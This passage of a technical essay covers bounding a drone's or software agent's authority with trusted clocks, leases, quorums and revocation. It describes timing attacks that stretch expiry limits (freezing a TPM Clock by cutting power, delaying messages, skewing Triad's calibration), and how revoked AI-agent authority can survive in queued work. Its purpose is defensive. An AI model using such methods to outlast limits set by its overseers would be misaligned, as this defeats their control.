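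A monotonic counter can establish the order of events without a clock. Measuring elapsed time requires a clock that runs at an accurate rate, whatever time it is set to. Calendar time also requires a person or server to set the clock correctly, so the device has to trust that source as well as its own oscillator.

Operating systems keep a wall clock, which software adjusts to match civil time, and a separate monotonic clock for measuring intervals. Davis's *Time as an Attack Surface* recommends the monotonic clock for durations, because setting a wall clock back can make expired login tokens valid again. Nasrullah and Anwar's *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD* points out that a malicious operating system can defeat its own security checks this way. On an ordinary computer the host controls both clocks, so coding agents lack a trusted clock.

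### What survives a loss of power

A timer counts the cycles of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, and stops when it loses power. The timer in the drone's secure element has its own battery, so it keeps counting while the rest of the drone is off. A chip without a battery restarts with only the values it saved. If the last saved time was 09:00 on 14 October, the current time could be a minute or a year later, but not earlier. The chip can reject a grant that had expired by the saved time, but it can't detect whether another grant has expired since.

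Signed messages can move this lower limit forward. If the control centre writes the date into each renewal, a renewal dated 16 October proves that 16 October has arrived. A hostile host can withhold recent messages, which leaves the limit far behind the present, but it can't forge one that moves the limit back.

### The clock in a TPM

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines two time values, Time and Clock. Time counts the milliseconds since the timing circuit last gained power, and software can't set it. Clock advances at the same rate, but the TPM saves it to permanent memory at intervals and continues from the saved value after a restart. Software authorised by the TPM's owner or the platform firmware can set Clock forward to make up for hours without power. No command sets it back, although a change of owner resets it to zero.

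Frequent saving would wear out the memory, so the specification allows up to 2<sup>22</sup> milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between saves. If the power fails just before a save, Clock restarts about 70 minutes behind and repeats values that it has already reported. The TPM keeps three more values that reveal such gaps:

- The reset count rises each time the TPM starts afresh and loses its previous state.
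- The restart count rises when the TPM resumes after a suspension, and also when the machine begins a new series of software measurements without a full restart. A full reset returns it to zero.
- The "safe" flag is off after a sudden loss of power and comes on again at the next save. While it is on, Clock is not repeating old values.

An owner can make the use of a key depend on any of these five values, for example with *tpm2_policycountertimer*, a command in the open-source toolkit tpm2-tools.

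Suppose the utility kept the take-off key in the TPM of the drone's host, under a policy that allows the key to be used until Clock has advanced 24 hours from the start of the grant. The Trusted Computing Group describes how an attacker can effectively stop time for such a key. The attacker switches the machine on, uses the key for less than the interval between saves of Clock, and cuts the power without an orderly shutdown. Clock then restarts from the same saved value each time. With saves 70 minutes apart, the attacker could keep using the key for an hour at a time indefinitely.

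If the policy also requires the safe flag, the key works only after Clock has passed another save, so Clock can't stand still. This also affects honest operators, because a flat battery could then ground the drone for 70 minutes after it restarts. Even with the flag, the TPM doesn't count the hours when it has no power. A drone that shuts down properly and runs for two hours a day therefore takes 12 days to use up 24 hours on Clock. The host's software normally sets Clock forward after each start, but an attacker who controls the host can skip that step.

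For machines outside a managed network, the specification suggests combining the values in a policy that allows access for, say, 20 minutes or two reboots. If such a policy tests Time in every session and permits the first session plus two reboots, the attacker gets three 20-minute sessions. That limits powered use to an hour, but the attacker could still use that hour next year.

### A clock that runs slow

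A clock can also run at the wrong speed. The specification requires Clock to advance within 15% of the true rate and lets authorised software adjust the rate by up to 15%. In the worst case the two errors multiply to 1.15<sup>2</sup> = 1.3225, which the specification rounds to 32.5%. If the TPM takes 1.3225 real hours to count one hour, a 24-hour grant lasts 31.7 hours. If "32.5% slow" means that the TPM counts only 0.675 hours in each real hour, the grant lasts 24 ÷ 0.675 = 35.6 hours, which is the safer upper bound to design for.

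To reach this worst case, the attacker needs the owner's or the platform's authorisation. A comment on the bug tracker Launchpad attributes a failed test to firmware TPMs that lack the adjustment function. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that some TPMs may not allow the adjustment at all. Even without an attack, a TPM can run 15% slow and still meet its specification, so 24 hours on its clock can last 28.2 hours. An attacker with physical access can also use temperature, voltage or electromagnetic interference, which Davis lists as ways to disturb an oscillator.

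### Delay attacks

A program with no clock of its own has to request the time from another source, and in most computers the host relays the reply. In a delay attack, a host that can't forge or alter the reply delays it instead.

In *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time*, Anwar and Srivastava carried out this attack on Intel SGX, which then had a trusted time service. The service sent its readings through the operating system in encrypted, authenticated messages. The researchers delayed each message by a random amount, up to one second. The intervals that the protected program measured were wrong by several seconds, although every reading was genuine. The paper also describes a scheduling attack, in which the operating system temporarily stops running the timekeeping program.

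If a clock reading of 11:29 reaches a program at 11:40, a lease that ended at 11:30 appears to have a minute left. Including a nonce in the request proves that the reading was taken after the request, but not how long the reply was delayed. To find that out, the program would have to time the exchange, which requires a reliable timer.

The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, has the same weakness. The client notes when it sends a request (*T*<sub>1</sub>) and when the reply arrives (*T*<sub>4</sub>). The server notes when it receives the request (*T*<sub>2</sub>) and when it answers (*T*<sub>3</sub>). The client then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

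θ = ((*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) + (*T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>)) ÷ 2

This assumes that both messages take equally long. Suppose the client's clock is exactly right and each message takes 15 milliseconds, so θ is zero. If an attacker holds the reply for ten seconds, *T*<sub>4</sub> is ten seconds later, θ becomes −5 seconds, and the client sets its correct clock back by five seconds. With an honest server, the error can't exceed half the round trip, so a client that can reliably measure elapsed time can limit the error by discarding slow replies.

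The drone's secure element doesn't request the time from an outside source, but its take-off tags pass through the host, and an intruder can delay those too. The intruder could obtain a tag at 11:29 and deliver it after the lease has ended. The motor controller would accept the tag because it covers the controller's current nonce. To prevent this, the controller must use its own timer to discard each nonce after a second or two.

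### TimeSeal and T3E

After describing these attacks, Anwar, Srivastava and two colleagues built TimeSeal, a protected clock for SGX programs, in 2019. It relied on SGX's own time function. That function has been deprecated by Intel since 2020, according to Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. SGX programs therefore needed another source of time, just as they needed another way to keep counters.

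T3E, published in 2023, gets the time from a TPM in the same machine. A verified reading takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so a T3E program uses each one more than once. T3E limits the number of uses and stalls the program when they run out. A host that delays the next reading therefore slows the program down, and its users may notice.

Bettinger and colleagues object that the right number of uses depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. Suppose each reading can be used 100 times. A busy server that checks the time 1,000 times a second needs a new reading every tenth of a second, so a delay is noticeable at once. An agent that makes one payment a minute and checks the time once before each could run on a single reading for 100 minutes without slowing down. Authority checks are often this infrequent, so T3E's defence is weakest where an expiry limit would need it. T3E also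 inherits the TPM's drift of up to 32.5% if the attacker can configure the TPM.

### Triad and its 2025 analysis

Triad, also from 2023, uses the time-stamp counter, a processor register that counts up at a fixed rate. On newer SGX processors, an enclave can read the register directly, and the host can change it only while the enclave is interrupted. After each interruption, a Triad enclave marks its time as tainted and requests the time from the other enclaves in its cluster. If none of them responds, it queries a remote time authority, such as an NTP server.

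The enclave also has to measure how many register counts make a second. It sends the time authority a request to reply after a set delay, and measures how far the register rises in the meantime. Encryption hides the requested delay from the host, but the host can estimate it from how long the reply takes.

Bettinger and colleagues used this to attack the calibration of one of three enclaves running on the same server. They delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds but not the immediate ones. The enclave then measured about 1.1 seconds' worth of counts for each second, and set its scale to 3,191 million counts a second instead of 2,900 million. Its clock ran at 2,900 ÷ 3,191 = 0.909 of the true rate, losing 91 milliseconds every second. At that speed, a 24-hour grant lasts 26.4 hours, and a longer delay would slow the clock further. When they delayed the immediate replies instead,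 the clock gained 113 milliseconds a second.

A fast clock makes authority expire early on its own machine, and in Triad the error also spread to other machines. A tainted enclave adopts a peer's time if it is later than its own. This keeps time from going backwards, but it also makes the whole cluster follow its fastest clock. The clocks of both honest enclaves jumped forward after contact with the compromised one. An attacker could use this to end every lease in the cluster early. To prolong a lease on one machine, the attacker would slow that machine's clock and prevent interruptions, so that the enclave never requested the time from its peers.

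The original Triad software is closed, so the researchers wrote their own version from its published description, which does not fully specify the calibration. The exact drift figures apply only to their version, but the rule of following the fastest clock comes from the original design. Without an attack, the clocks in one run drifted by about 110 microseconds a second, or 9.5 seconds a day, compared with the 1.3 seconds a day that NTP tolerates. That drift would matter little to a ten-minute lease. The enclaves could supply the time for more than 98% of a 30-minute run and up to 99.9% of an eight-hour one. The attacks on calibration did not reduce this availability, so operators could not have detected them from an interruption in service.

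### TriHaRd

*TriHaRd*, the successor proposed by Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2026), changes both weak points. It calibrates over about 100 seconds, so a delay of a fraction of a second does much less harm, and then corrects the clock only in small steps. Enclaves still compare clocks but no longer copy one another's time.

In a cluster of 2*f* + 1 machines, up to *f* may have hostile hosts. An enclave supplies the time only if its clock agrees with the time authority and with the clocks of *f* other enclaves, which must confirm the agreement. At most *f* − 1 of the other machines can be hostile to begin with if one machine already is, so a hostile machine needs at least one honest machine to agree with it. An enclave also marks its own time as tainted after 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so a host can't avoid the check by not interrupting the enclave.

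Without an attack, the clocks on separate cloud machines stayed within one millisecond of the reference. On a single machine, they were available about 99.98% of the time. The researchers then slowed one of three clocks and moved it forward before each check to hide the error. The clock's error stayed within 130 microseconds, but its enclave could supply the time for only 60% of the period. An enclave with a fast clock no longer agreed with its peers and became unavailable.

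The tests have some gaps because they simulated both the attacker's changes to the register, using code inside the enclave, and a processor feature for detecting interruptions, which the cloud machines lacked. The assumption about hostile hosts matters more in practice, because a company that rents all its machines from one cloud provider has no honest majority against that provider. The protocol also assumes that the attacker wants to keep the time service running, which is reasonable for expiry if the program refuses to act when it can't obtain the time.

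| System | Time source | Clock error under attack | Availability | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeal | SGX time function | Several seconds for the function itself, without TimeSeal's protection | Relies on a function deprecated since 2020 | Programs outside the TEE |
| T3E | TPM in the same machine | Up to 32.5% if the attacker configures the TPM | Stalls when a reading has no uses left | Programs that rarely check the time |
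| Triad | Processor register, peers and a time authority | −91 or +113 milliseconds a second in the 2025 tests | 98% to 99.9%, unaffected by the attack | Calibration, and honest peers of a fast clock |
| TriHaRd | Processor register and a time authority, with checks by peers | Within 130 microseconds | About 99.98%; 60% for the attacked enclave | Clusters with a hostile majority |

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP need less of this machinery. They protect the time-stamp counter even from a hostile hypervisor, so software can use it to measure elapsed time. But the owner has to trust a whole operating system inside the protected area, which is harder to audit than a small enclave.

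Small devices with ARM processors often have a sound time source too, but getting its readings to ordinary programs is difficult. Nasrullah and Anwar built TIMEGUARD to do this. A program requests the time by accessing a protected area of memory, which alerts the trusted software directly and bypasses the operating system. TIMEGUARD was accurate to a microsecond when using 3.9% of processor time, and to tens of milliseconds when using 1.2%. Enforcing an authority limit often doesn't require delivering the time to programs, because the component that holds the clock can check the expiry itself and release only the result.

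### How long a lease can outlast its last renewal

The drone's secure element works this way, so its lease has a firm maximum length. Let *L* be the length of the lease and *r* the slowest rate at which the secure element's timer can run, where 1 is the true rate. A renewal takes three steps.

1. At real time *t*<sub>0</sub>, the secure element sends a nonce and records its timer reading.
2. The control centre's HSM signs a renewal that contains the nonce, at real time *s*. The nonce didn't exist before *t*<sub>0</sub>, so *s* can't be earlier than *t*<sub>0</sub>.
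3. When the renewal arrives, the secure element sets the end of the lease to the recorded reading plus *L*. The time of arrival doesn't enter into it.

The timer needs at most *L* ÷ *r* of real time to count *L*. Authority under this renewal therefore ends no later than

*t*<sub>0</sub> + *L* ÷ *r* ≤ *s* + *L* ÷ *r*

The drone's authority ends within *L* ÷ *r* of the control centre's last signature. For a ten-minute lease, that is 14.8 minutes at the worst TPM rate of 0.675, or 11.8 minutes with a timer that runs 15% slow. A tag that the secure element issues at the last moment can add only the second or two for which the motor controller keeps its nonce.

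Network delay uses up part of the lease. If a renewal takes two minutes to arrive, the drone has eight minutes left, and a renewal that takes more than ten minutes expires before it arrives. An intruder who holds messages back can therefore end the drone's authority early but can't extend it.

If the secure element instead started counting when the renewal arrived, the host could delay the lease's expiry by holding the renewal back. Suppose the control centre signs a renewal at 11:50 and then stops issuing them because it suspects a break-in. The host could deliver that renewal at 15:00 and have a valid lease until 15:10. If the secure element allowed several unanswered nonces at once, the host could collect a renewal for each and deliver them one at a time, ten minutes apart.

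If the lease is counted from the nonce and the secure element sends its next nonce only when the lease ends, the drone can't take off until the reply arrives, perhaps a second or two later. Sending the nonce a minute early removes this gap but raises the number of renewals from 144 to 160 a day.

A lease also limits how far a slow clock can extend the 24-hour grant. The control centre can keep calendar time and stop renewing the lease when the 24 hours are over. If the drone relied only on its own timer at the worst TPM rate, it could overrun by 11.6 hours, enough for 58 flights at one every 12 minutes if the counter didn't stop it at 40. With the lease, the timer has to measure only ten minutes at a time, so the overrun is at most 14.8 minutes, or two flights.

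The bound depends on knowing *r*, and an attacker with physical access may push a timer outside its specification. The control centre can watch for this if the secure element sends an authenticated timer reading with each nonce. After a day, a timer running at 0.675 of the correct rate is 7.8 hours behind. The host could hide part of this error by delaying messages, but a message delayed longer than the lease cannot produce a usable renewal, so the host can hide only about a quarter of an hour.

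If the timer loses power, the secure element should treat the lease as expired. If the aircraft is within radio range, a new nonce and renewal restore the lease in seconds. The design of the gate determines what the aircraft should do if its lease ends during a flight.

### Where calendar time comes from

The control centre still needs a source for the date, and so does a device that works alone for weeks. Satellite navigation is the usual source. Its signals reach the ground at about −130 dBm, below the level of background noise, so a nearby transmitter can block or imitate them. Most civilian signals carry no cryptographic proof of origin, according to *In Time We Trust* (Geor, 2026), written for the power-equipment maker SEL. An attacker can also record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late.

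Europe's Galileo system has an authentication scheme, OSNMA, but Geor reports that few users had adopted it by February 2026. The scheme authenticates the navigation message but not when the signal arrives, so it doesn't rule out a late rebroadcast. Galileo also publishes each verification key some time after the message that the key protects. Once a key is public, anyone can forge old messages with it, so a receiver has to start with roughly the right time.

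Network Time Security (NTS), an internet standard since 2020, adds authentication to NTP. The client opens an encrypted connection to agree on keys with a server, and both sides then authenticate their time messages. This prevents forgery and replay but not delay. The first connection also relies on a certificate with an expiry date, which a device can't check properly if it has no estimate of the current date. Using several servers helps if most of them, and the links to them, are trustworthy. But an attacker who controls the client's gateway can delay the replies from all of them, as Anwar and Srivastava note.

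Roughtime, which Google introduced in 2016, suits devices that need the time only to within a few seconds. The client sends a nonce, and the server signs it together with the time and a margin of error. The client derives its next nonce from that reply and sends it to a different server. The chain of signed replies shows the order in which the servers answered. If one of them gives a time that contradicts the chain, the client can publish the signed replies as evidence of the disagreement. Roughtime was still an internet draft in 2025, and fewer public servers support it than support NTP.

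Other time sources have narrower uses. The Precision Time Protocol keeps clocks on one network closely synchronized, but its security features are optional and manufacturers implement them unevenly. Geor also mentions satellites in low orbit, whose stronger signals are harder to imitate, and eLoran, a ground-based radio system that is difficult to jam, but the use of both is limited by their coverage.

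The drone can limit the harm from a false time source by letting external time end authority early but never prolong it. An attacker who feeds the drone yesterday's date then gains nothing. A future date grounds the drone, but an attacker at level 3 could do that anyway by blocking renewals. The secure element should not save the false date permanently, because a forward-only clock that has jumped to 2040 cannot be set back and would void every later grant.

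### Doing without calendar time

A count can replace an expiry date when the number of actions matters more than when they happen. An attacker then gains nothing by stopping the clock, but unused flights don't expire. If someone steals the drone with 23 flights left and keeps it for a year, it will still have 23 flights left. A revocation epoch could cancel them, but only if the new epoch number reached the drone.

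If the operator can reach the device regularly, a lease is usually the better substitute. The device then only has to measure a few minutes of elapsed time, while a server keeps track of the date. The control centre can enforce the nesting rule at tower 311 this way by issuing grants for that tower only after 1 August. A bank can likewise use its own calendar to enforce an agent's monthly spending limit, whatever date the agent's computer shows.

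In the valley without radio, neither substitute is enough if the utility wants the day's authority to end by the next morning. The secure element has to time the full 24 hours alone, with a battery that lasts at least that long. The utility can allow for a slow timer by setting a shorter period. If the timer could run as slowly as 0.675 times the correct rate, a setting of 16.2 hours guarantees that the authority ends within 24 hours, but a drone with an accurate timer then loses 7.8 hours of permitted flying. A better oscillator would restore almost all of that time, since a timer accurate to 100 parts per million is off by at most 8.6 seconds a day.

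## Who can raise, renew or revoke authority

A reliable counter and timer keep the drone within the limits stored in its secure element, but the utility must be able to change those limits. It sends a grant every morning, replaces lost smart cards and installs corrected firmware. An attacker who can do any of these things can get around the limits without tampering with the counter or timer.

| Route | Legitimate use on the drone | What an attacker gains |
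|---|---|---|
| New grant | The control centre signs each day's 40 flights | Any allowance, level or duration that a grant can express |
| Renewal | The control centre extends the lease every ten minutes | Authority that the utility wanted to end |
| Revocation | The utility raises the epoch after a suspected break-in | A grounded drone or, by blocking the message, continued use of a cancelled grant |
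| Credential replacement | The utility installs a new safety officer's public key | A drone that obeys the attacker's own signatures |
| Recovery | The utility restores a drone whose secure element has lost its state | A fresh allowance |
| Firmware update | The supplier fixes a flaw in the secure element | Code that skips the checks |
| Disabling the device | A technician runs the motors on a test bench | Action with no check at all |

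Grants, renewals and revocations follow the secure element's rules, while the other four routes change or remove those rules. Because owners rarely use those four routes, they can easily leave them protected by only a single administrator's password, even when the daily routes are well protected.

### Three holders out of five

A quorum divides such a power among several people. Suppose the utility names five key holders, gives each a smart card, and has the secure element accept a new public key only with valid signatures from three of them. Two corrupt holders then can't raise the drone's authority on their own. But if three holders lose their cards, the utility can no longer raise the drone's authority or replace any of its keys.

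An *m*-of-*n* quorum withstands *m* − 1 corrupt holders and *n* − *m* lost cards. A three-of-five rule therefore withstands two of each, while four-of-five withstands three corrupt holders but only one lost card. If each of five holders independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be about 0.12%. That figure does not apply if one IT administrator can reissue all five cards, because an attacker could then meet the quorum by corrupting that administrator alone.

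A quorum can also protect a single secret, such as the master key for an HSM's backups. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret *K* so that any three of five shares restore it and any two reveal nothing. The method picks random numbers *a* and *b* and computes, modulo a prime *p*,

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*²

The holders receive *f*(1) to *f*(5). Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate its value at zero, which is *K*. With *p* = 17, *K* = 11, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the shares are 2, 16, 2, 11 and 9. Holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3 × 2 − 3 × 16 + 2 = −40, which equals 11 modulo 17. Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about *K*, because each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one possible value of the third share. Real systems use far larger primes.

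A restored key exists in one place, and whoever controls that place can use it for anything. Separate signatures are better for approving changes, because each holder's signature approves only one change and the record shows who signed.

### The key ceremony of the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Digital signatures protect its answers, and the chain of signatures starts at the root key signing key (KSK). ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in HSMs at two sites in the United States. It uses the key about four times a year, in a ceremony that anyone can watch online.

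1. At least three of the site's seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN, enter a guarded room with ICANN staff and witnesses.
2. Staff open one safe that contains the HSM and another that contains deposit boxes. Each officer has the physical key to one box and takes out a credential for the HSM.
3. The officers' credentials activate the HSM, which staff have connected to a laptop without a hard drive.
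4. The company Verisign, which maintains the root zone, has sent a file of the public keys it will use over the next three months. Someone reads the file's hash aloud, and the participants compare it with Verisign's own record.
5. The HSM signs the keys. Staff then deactivate it and seal the equipment and credentials in tamper-evident bags.

The HSM checks only that enough officers have presented their credentials, so the people in the room have to check that the file is the right one.

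The DNS root key is now changing for the second time. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that this is harder than changing any other DNS key because there is no higher key to sign the new one, so the old key has to sign it. Whether the new key is trusted then depends on resolvers, the servers that look up names for users. According to ICANN, the new key, KSK-2024, first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and resolvers that update automatically had to observe it for 30 days before trusting it. More than 95% of the resolvers that report their status have adopted it. KSK-2024 is due to take over all signing from the old key on 11 October 2026, and DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

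The 30-day wait also stops a thief with the old key from installing a successor at once. During the wait, a resolver restarts the 30 days if it receives a validly signed set of keys that lacks the new one, so the thief would have to control what the resolver receives for a month.

A quorum can also delay the key's owner, as happened with this key change. The operators intend to change the key every three years, but KSK-2017 will have signed for eight by the time it stops. According to slides from NOG.fi, a group of Finnish network operators, the trusted representatives couldn't travel during the pandemic, which delayed a change planned for 2021. The operators then generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. ICANN kept the regular ceremonies going by letting credential holders attend by video. People on site have to handle the remote holders'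 credentials, so the holders' independence then depends on the staff and on everyone watching.

### One person to lower, a quorum to raise

Gathering three people takes time, which matters little when the utility replaces a key but a great deal when it suspects a break-in at two in the morning. An asymmetric rule lets any one of the five holders lower the drone's authority but requires three of them together to raise it.

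The main argument for the rule is speed. If each holder has a 20% chance of being out of reach at night, the utility will fail to reach three of them on about 6% of nights, but will fail to reach any on only 0.03%. The rule also limits what a thief can do with a stolen card. The thief can ground the drone but can't authorize extra flights, and an attacker who controls the host can ground it anyway.

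An attacker also needs only one holder. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 23%. One angry employee could ground the whole fleet, and keep grounding it until the utility removed that person's key. With inspection drones, the utility would lose some days of inspections. For a machine that runs a ventilator or a cooling pump, a sudden loss of authority could be the worst outcome, so the rule's assumption that less authority is safer doesn't hold there. An attacker may also ground drones to provoke a recovery. If the control centre restores grounded drones through a hurried procedure that one administrator can approve, the attacker can use a false alarm to bypass the quorum.

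It can also be hard to tell whether a change lowers authority. Removing tower 311 from a list of permitted towers does so, but removing it from a list of forbidden towers raises authority. Removing key holders can also give the remaining holders more authority. If the rule requires a majority of current holders, a holder who removes two colleagues cuts the quorum from three to two.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a usable test. A change weakens a control if it does any of the following:

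- creates a new way to bring about the action;
- lets the action avoid the check;
- takes away someone's veto over it;
- makes an approval obtainable that was not obtainable before;
- reduces the set of independent parties the action requires.

By this test, removing two colleagues under the majority rule weakens the control, so it should need the quorum.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a layered design for company software in which only one layer can broaden the authorised acts by itself. The book labels this claim a heuristic without formal proof. Under this design, whoever controls that layer can raise authority alone.

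For the drone, the asymmetric rule seems right with two additions. An order from one holder should only be able to suspend flights or raise the revocation epoch by one, and lifting a suspension should require three holders. If one message could raise a 32-bit epoch straight to its maximum of 4,294,967,295, the utility could never raise it again and would lose its means of revocation.

### Revocation epochs and the device that hears late

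Suppose the utility suspects at 10:00 that someone has misused its signing server. Revocation then works as follows.

1. A key holder signs the message "drone 14, epoch 8", and the control centre sends it by radio.
2. The host passes the message to the secure element, which verifies the signature and checks that 8 is one more than its stored epoch. A repeated or old message fails this comparison, so the message needs no nonce.
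3. The secure element writes 8 to permanent memory. From then on it refuses take-offs under the morning's grant, which contains a 7, regardless of how many flights or hours are left.
4. It returns an authenticated confirmation that its epoch is now 8.
5. When the utility trusts its server again, the control centre signs a new grant with epoch 8.

The secure element stores only one number, no matter how many grants the utility has cancelled. But moving to epoch 8 voids sound grants along with suspect ones. If flying and payload release had separate epochs, the utility could cancel the grants for one and keep those for the other.

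If the drone is in the valley without radio until 17:00, it can't receive the revocation message for seven hours. Until then, the secure element receives the same inputs as it would without a revocation, so it must behave the same way, whatever cryptography it uses. A device allowed to act alone for a given period can therefore keep acting for up to that long after its owner revokes its authority. With a 24-hour lease and 30 flights left at 10:00, the drone could make all 30 before it returned. With a ten-minute lease, it would stop within about a quarter of an hour, even with the slow timer considered earlier.

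A hostile host can cause the same delay by discarding the message. Without confirmation, the control centre must assume the old grant is still valid until the lease is certain to have expired.

By contrast, a DNS resolver that learns late about a new root key fails safely but stops working, because it rejects valid answers. Verisign points to the nearly two years before the new key's first use as time for the remaining resolvers to catch up. The utility can't allow such a period before a revocation, because that would give the intruder notice.

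### Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

Raising the epoch in the secure element stops the drone's take-offs, but it doesn't stop work that the drone's agent has already requested from other systems. For example, if the agent asked a cloud agent at 09:50 to book a repair crew for tower 311, and the cloud agent put an order in a contractor's queue, raising the epoch doesn't remove that order.

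*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for software agents. In its example, two independent sources of authority, A and B, support one remote worker. Under A, an agent has left a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. The controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's login token and sees its process exit. The worker can still pick up the message and complete the reserved transaction. Shutting down the worker would also be wrong, because it may have legitimate work under B.

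Their protocol starts by raising A's epoch at the issuer, which prevents anyone from creating or extending authority under the old epoch. Each service that carries out actions still accepts the old authority until it installs its own barrier, called a fence. Actions the service accepted before installing the fence remain valid, but it must issue a receipt showing the order of events.

The protocol then has to account for everything that could still use the old authority:

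- login tokens and other credentials derived from the original one;
- delegated tasks and child processes;
- timers, scheduled jobs, retries and automatic callbacks;
- reservations and operations that are ready to complete;
- messages on their way from one service to another.

Messages need separate treatment because the sending and receiving services can both report accurately and still miss one. The sender may report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a message, and the receiver may report that nothing has come in just before that message arrives. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier and freezes the list of outstanding messages when the epoch rises. Each message on the list must end in exactly one of three ways: a task on the inventory accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it passes an enforced deadline.

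When two parties, A and B, authorise the same work, the system has to record whether either one's authority is enough or both are needed. If either is enough and A's authority ends, the worker may continue under B's, but only after an explicit step reauthorises the same remaining operation. If both are needed, the work has to stop. Just deleting the reference to A from the worker's record would let the worker keep using A's authority under another name.

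A verifier then returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and never treats a timeout as success. Zhu and Wang prove that whenever it returns "quiescent", no listed service can accept an action under the old authority after its fence, and receipts cover the relevant actions accepted earlier. The verdict doesn't mean that those earlier actions have been undone.

The proof depends on nine assumptions. The issuer must check every extension of authority, and nobody can forge the evidence. Epoch changes, fences and receipts must survive crashes. Every task must record the authority it relies on, and the list of services and message channels must be complete. Each fence must work, each message must have one recorded outcome, and each switch to another authority must happen in a single step. To prove that the process eventually finishes, Zhu and Wang also assume that every service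 eventually responds and that the outstanding work is finite. They show that no outside observer can always reach a correct yes-or-no answer if a service offers neither a full inventory nor a fence.

The complete list of paths is probably the hardest assumption to meet. *Governed MCP* miscounted the paths on a single machine, and an agent's delegated work may pass through many companies. Zhu and Wang's tests don't address this assumption, because they ran on a local program with no outside services. The program accepted the late action in two runs with cancellation alone and in one with a new epoch but no fence, and rejected it in both basic runs with an epoch change and a fence. All 17 scenarios gave the expected result, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 deliberately altered records. These results show that the program follows the protocol. Whether a contractor would add a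 fence to its booking system depends as much on commercial factors as on technical ones.

### Finding the coalitions that can cause an action

An owner also needs to know who could bring about an action through any of the available routes. The method in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* answers this, although its evidence comes from an interested party. Wu and colleagues work for Havenlon, a Chinese security company that paid for the research and makes the product they analyse. The paper is a preprint without peer review. In outline, the method works like this:

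1. Choose one specific action, such as a single signature, and define the moment at which it has happened.
2. Group the components into trust domains. Components belong to one domain if the same party can administer, update or recover them.
3. List every route to the action, including updates, recovery, credential replacement and maintenance modes.
4. For each route *w*, write down Req(*w*), the set of domains whose contribution it needs.
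5. Delete every set that contains a smaller set from the list.

A coalition *X* can cause the action if Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for some route *w*, and the sets left at the end are the smallest such coalitions. In one of the paper's examples, a signing appliance normally needs the domain that sends commands and the domain that checks and signs them. A third domain controls firmware updates and can install a maintenance mode that signs without the check. The smallest coalitions are therefore the first two domains together and the update domain alone. In another example, a payment needs two approvals out of three, but all three approvers recover lost credentials through the same identity service, so that service can supply both approvals by itself.

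Havenlon's own product signs messages with a protected key. In the model, the ordinary route to a signature needs five domains: a Linux computer, a user's signature, a cloud service's signature, a checking processor called the Arbiter, and the security component that signs. The Linux computer can also write new certificates into the Arbiter, and Wu and colleagues found no separate approval for this in the code they inspected. An attacker who controls the Linux computer could therefore replace the user's and the cloud service's certificates with ones for the attacker's own keys. This route needs only three domains because it doesn't require the two outside signers.

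Even "three" may make the product sound safer than it is. The Arbiter and the security component count towards the three because the signature requires them, but neither has to be corrupt. After the replacement, the Linux computer can supply everything that the Arbiter checks, and the Arbiter accepts it under its normal rules. The paper warns that treating automatic services as free to choose inflates the number of parties required. It also assumes that the Arbiter and the security component are under independent control, leaves firmware replacement out of the main model, and relies on source code that outsiders can't inspect. The result describes a model of the product and doesn't establish how deployed units behave.

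The method can be applied to the drone's payload release by treating the secure element and the release mechanism as machines that follow their rules. In this example, three of the five key holders can replace any public key in the secure element, and only the chip's supplier signs its firmware.

| Route to a release | Parties needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Drone's host, control centre, safety officer |
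| Replacement of the control centre's and officer's public keys | Drone's host, any three key holders |
| Firmware that omits the checks | Drone's host, chip supplier |

An intruder who already controls the host needs the control centre and the officer, any three of the five key holders, or the supplier alone. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the drone has 12 smallest coalitions. The utility can close the supplier's route by making the secure element also require three holders' signatures on every firmware update. Any coalition that used the supplier would then also include three holders, who could release the payload without the supplier, so 11 smallest coalitions would remain.

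Card recovery could undo these protections. If one IT administrator can reissue the key holders' smart cards and also manages the software on the drone's host, that person can issue three cards, replace the public keys and send the release order. Every other coalition includes the host, which the administrator controls, so the list reduces to the administrator alone. Requiring each holder to collect a new card in person, with another holder as witness, would restore the quorum with little extra effort.

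The method can analyse only the routes that someone has listed. If nobody lists a test switch that opens the release mechanism without a tag, the analysis will not show that a technician in the hangar can drop the payload without a signature.

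## Connecting the device to the action, and stopping safely

A technician's test switch bypasses the payload controls because it opens the release mechanism without any output from the secure element. A secure element limits only the actions that cannot happen without it, so the mechanism that enforces this dependence needs as much care as the secure element itself.

### Three gates

Suppose a software agent pays suppliers from an account on the Ethereum blockchain, and a secure element holds the account's key. Every computer in the network checks for a valid signature and rejects any transfer without one. An intruder on the agent's machine can't skip this check, because it runs on thousands of computers that belong to other people. *Implementation of Ethereum Accounts and Transactions on Embedded IoT Devices* (2022) reports that a 180 MHz microcontroller took at most about 0.12 seconds per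 signature, so signing doesn't need powerful hardware.

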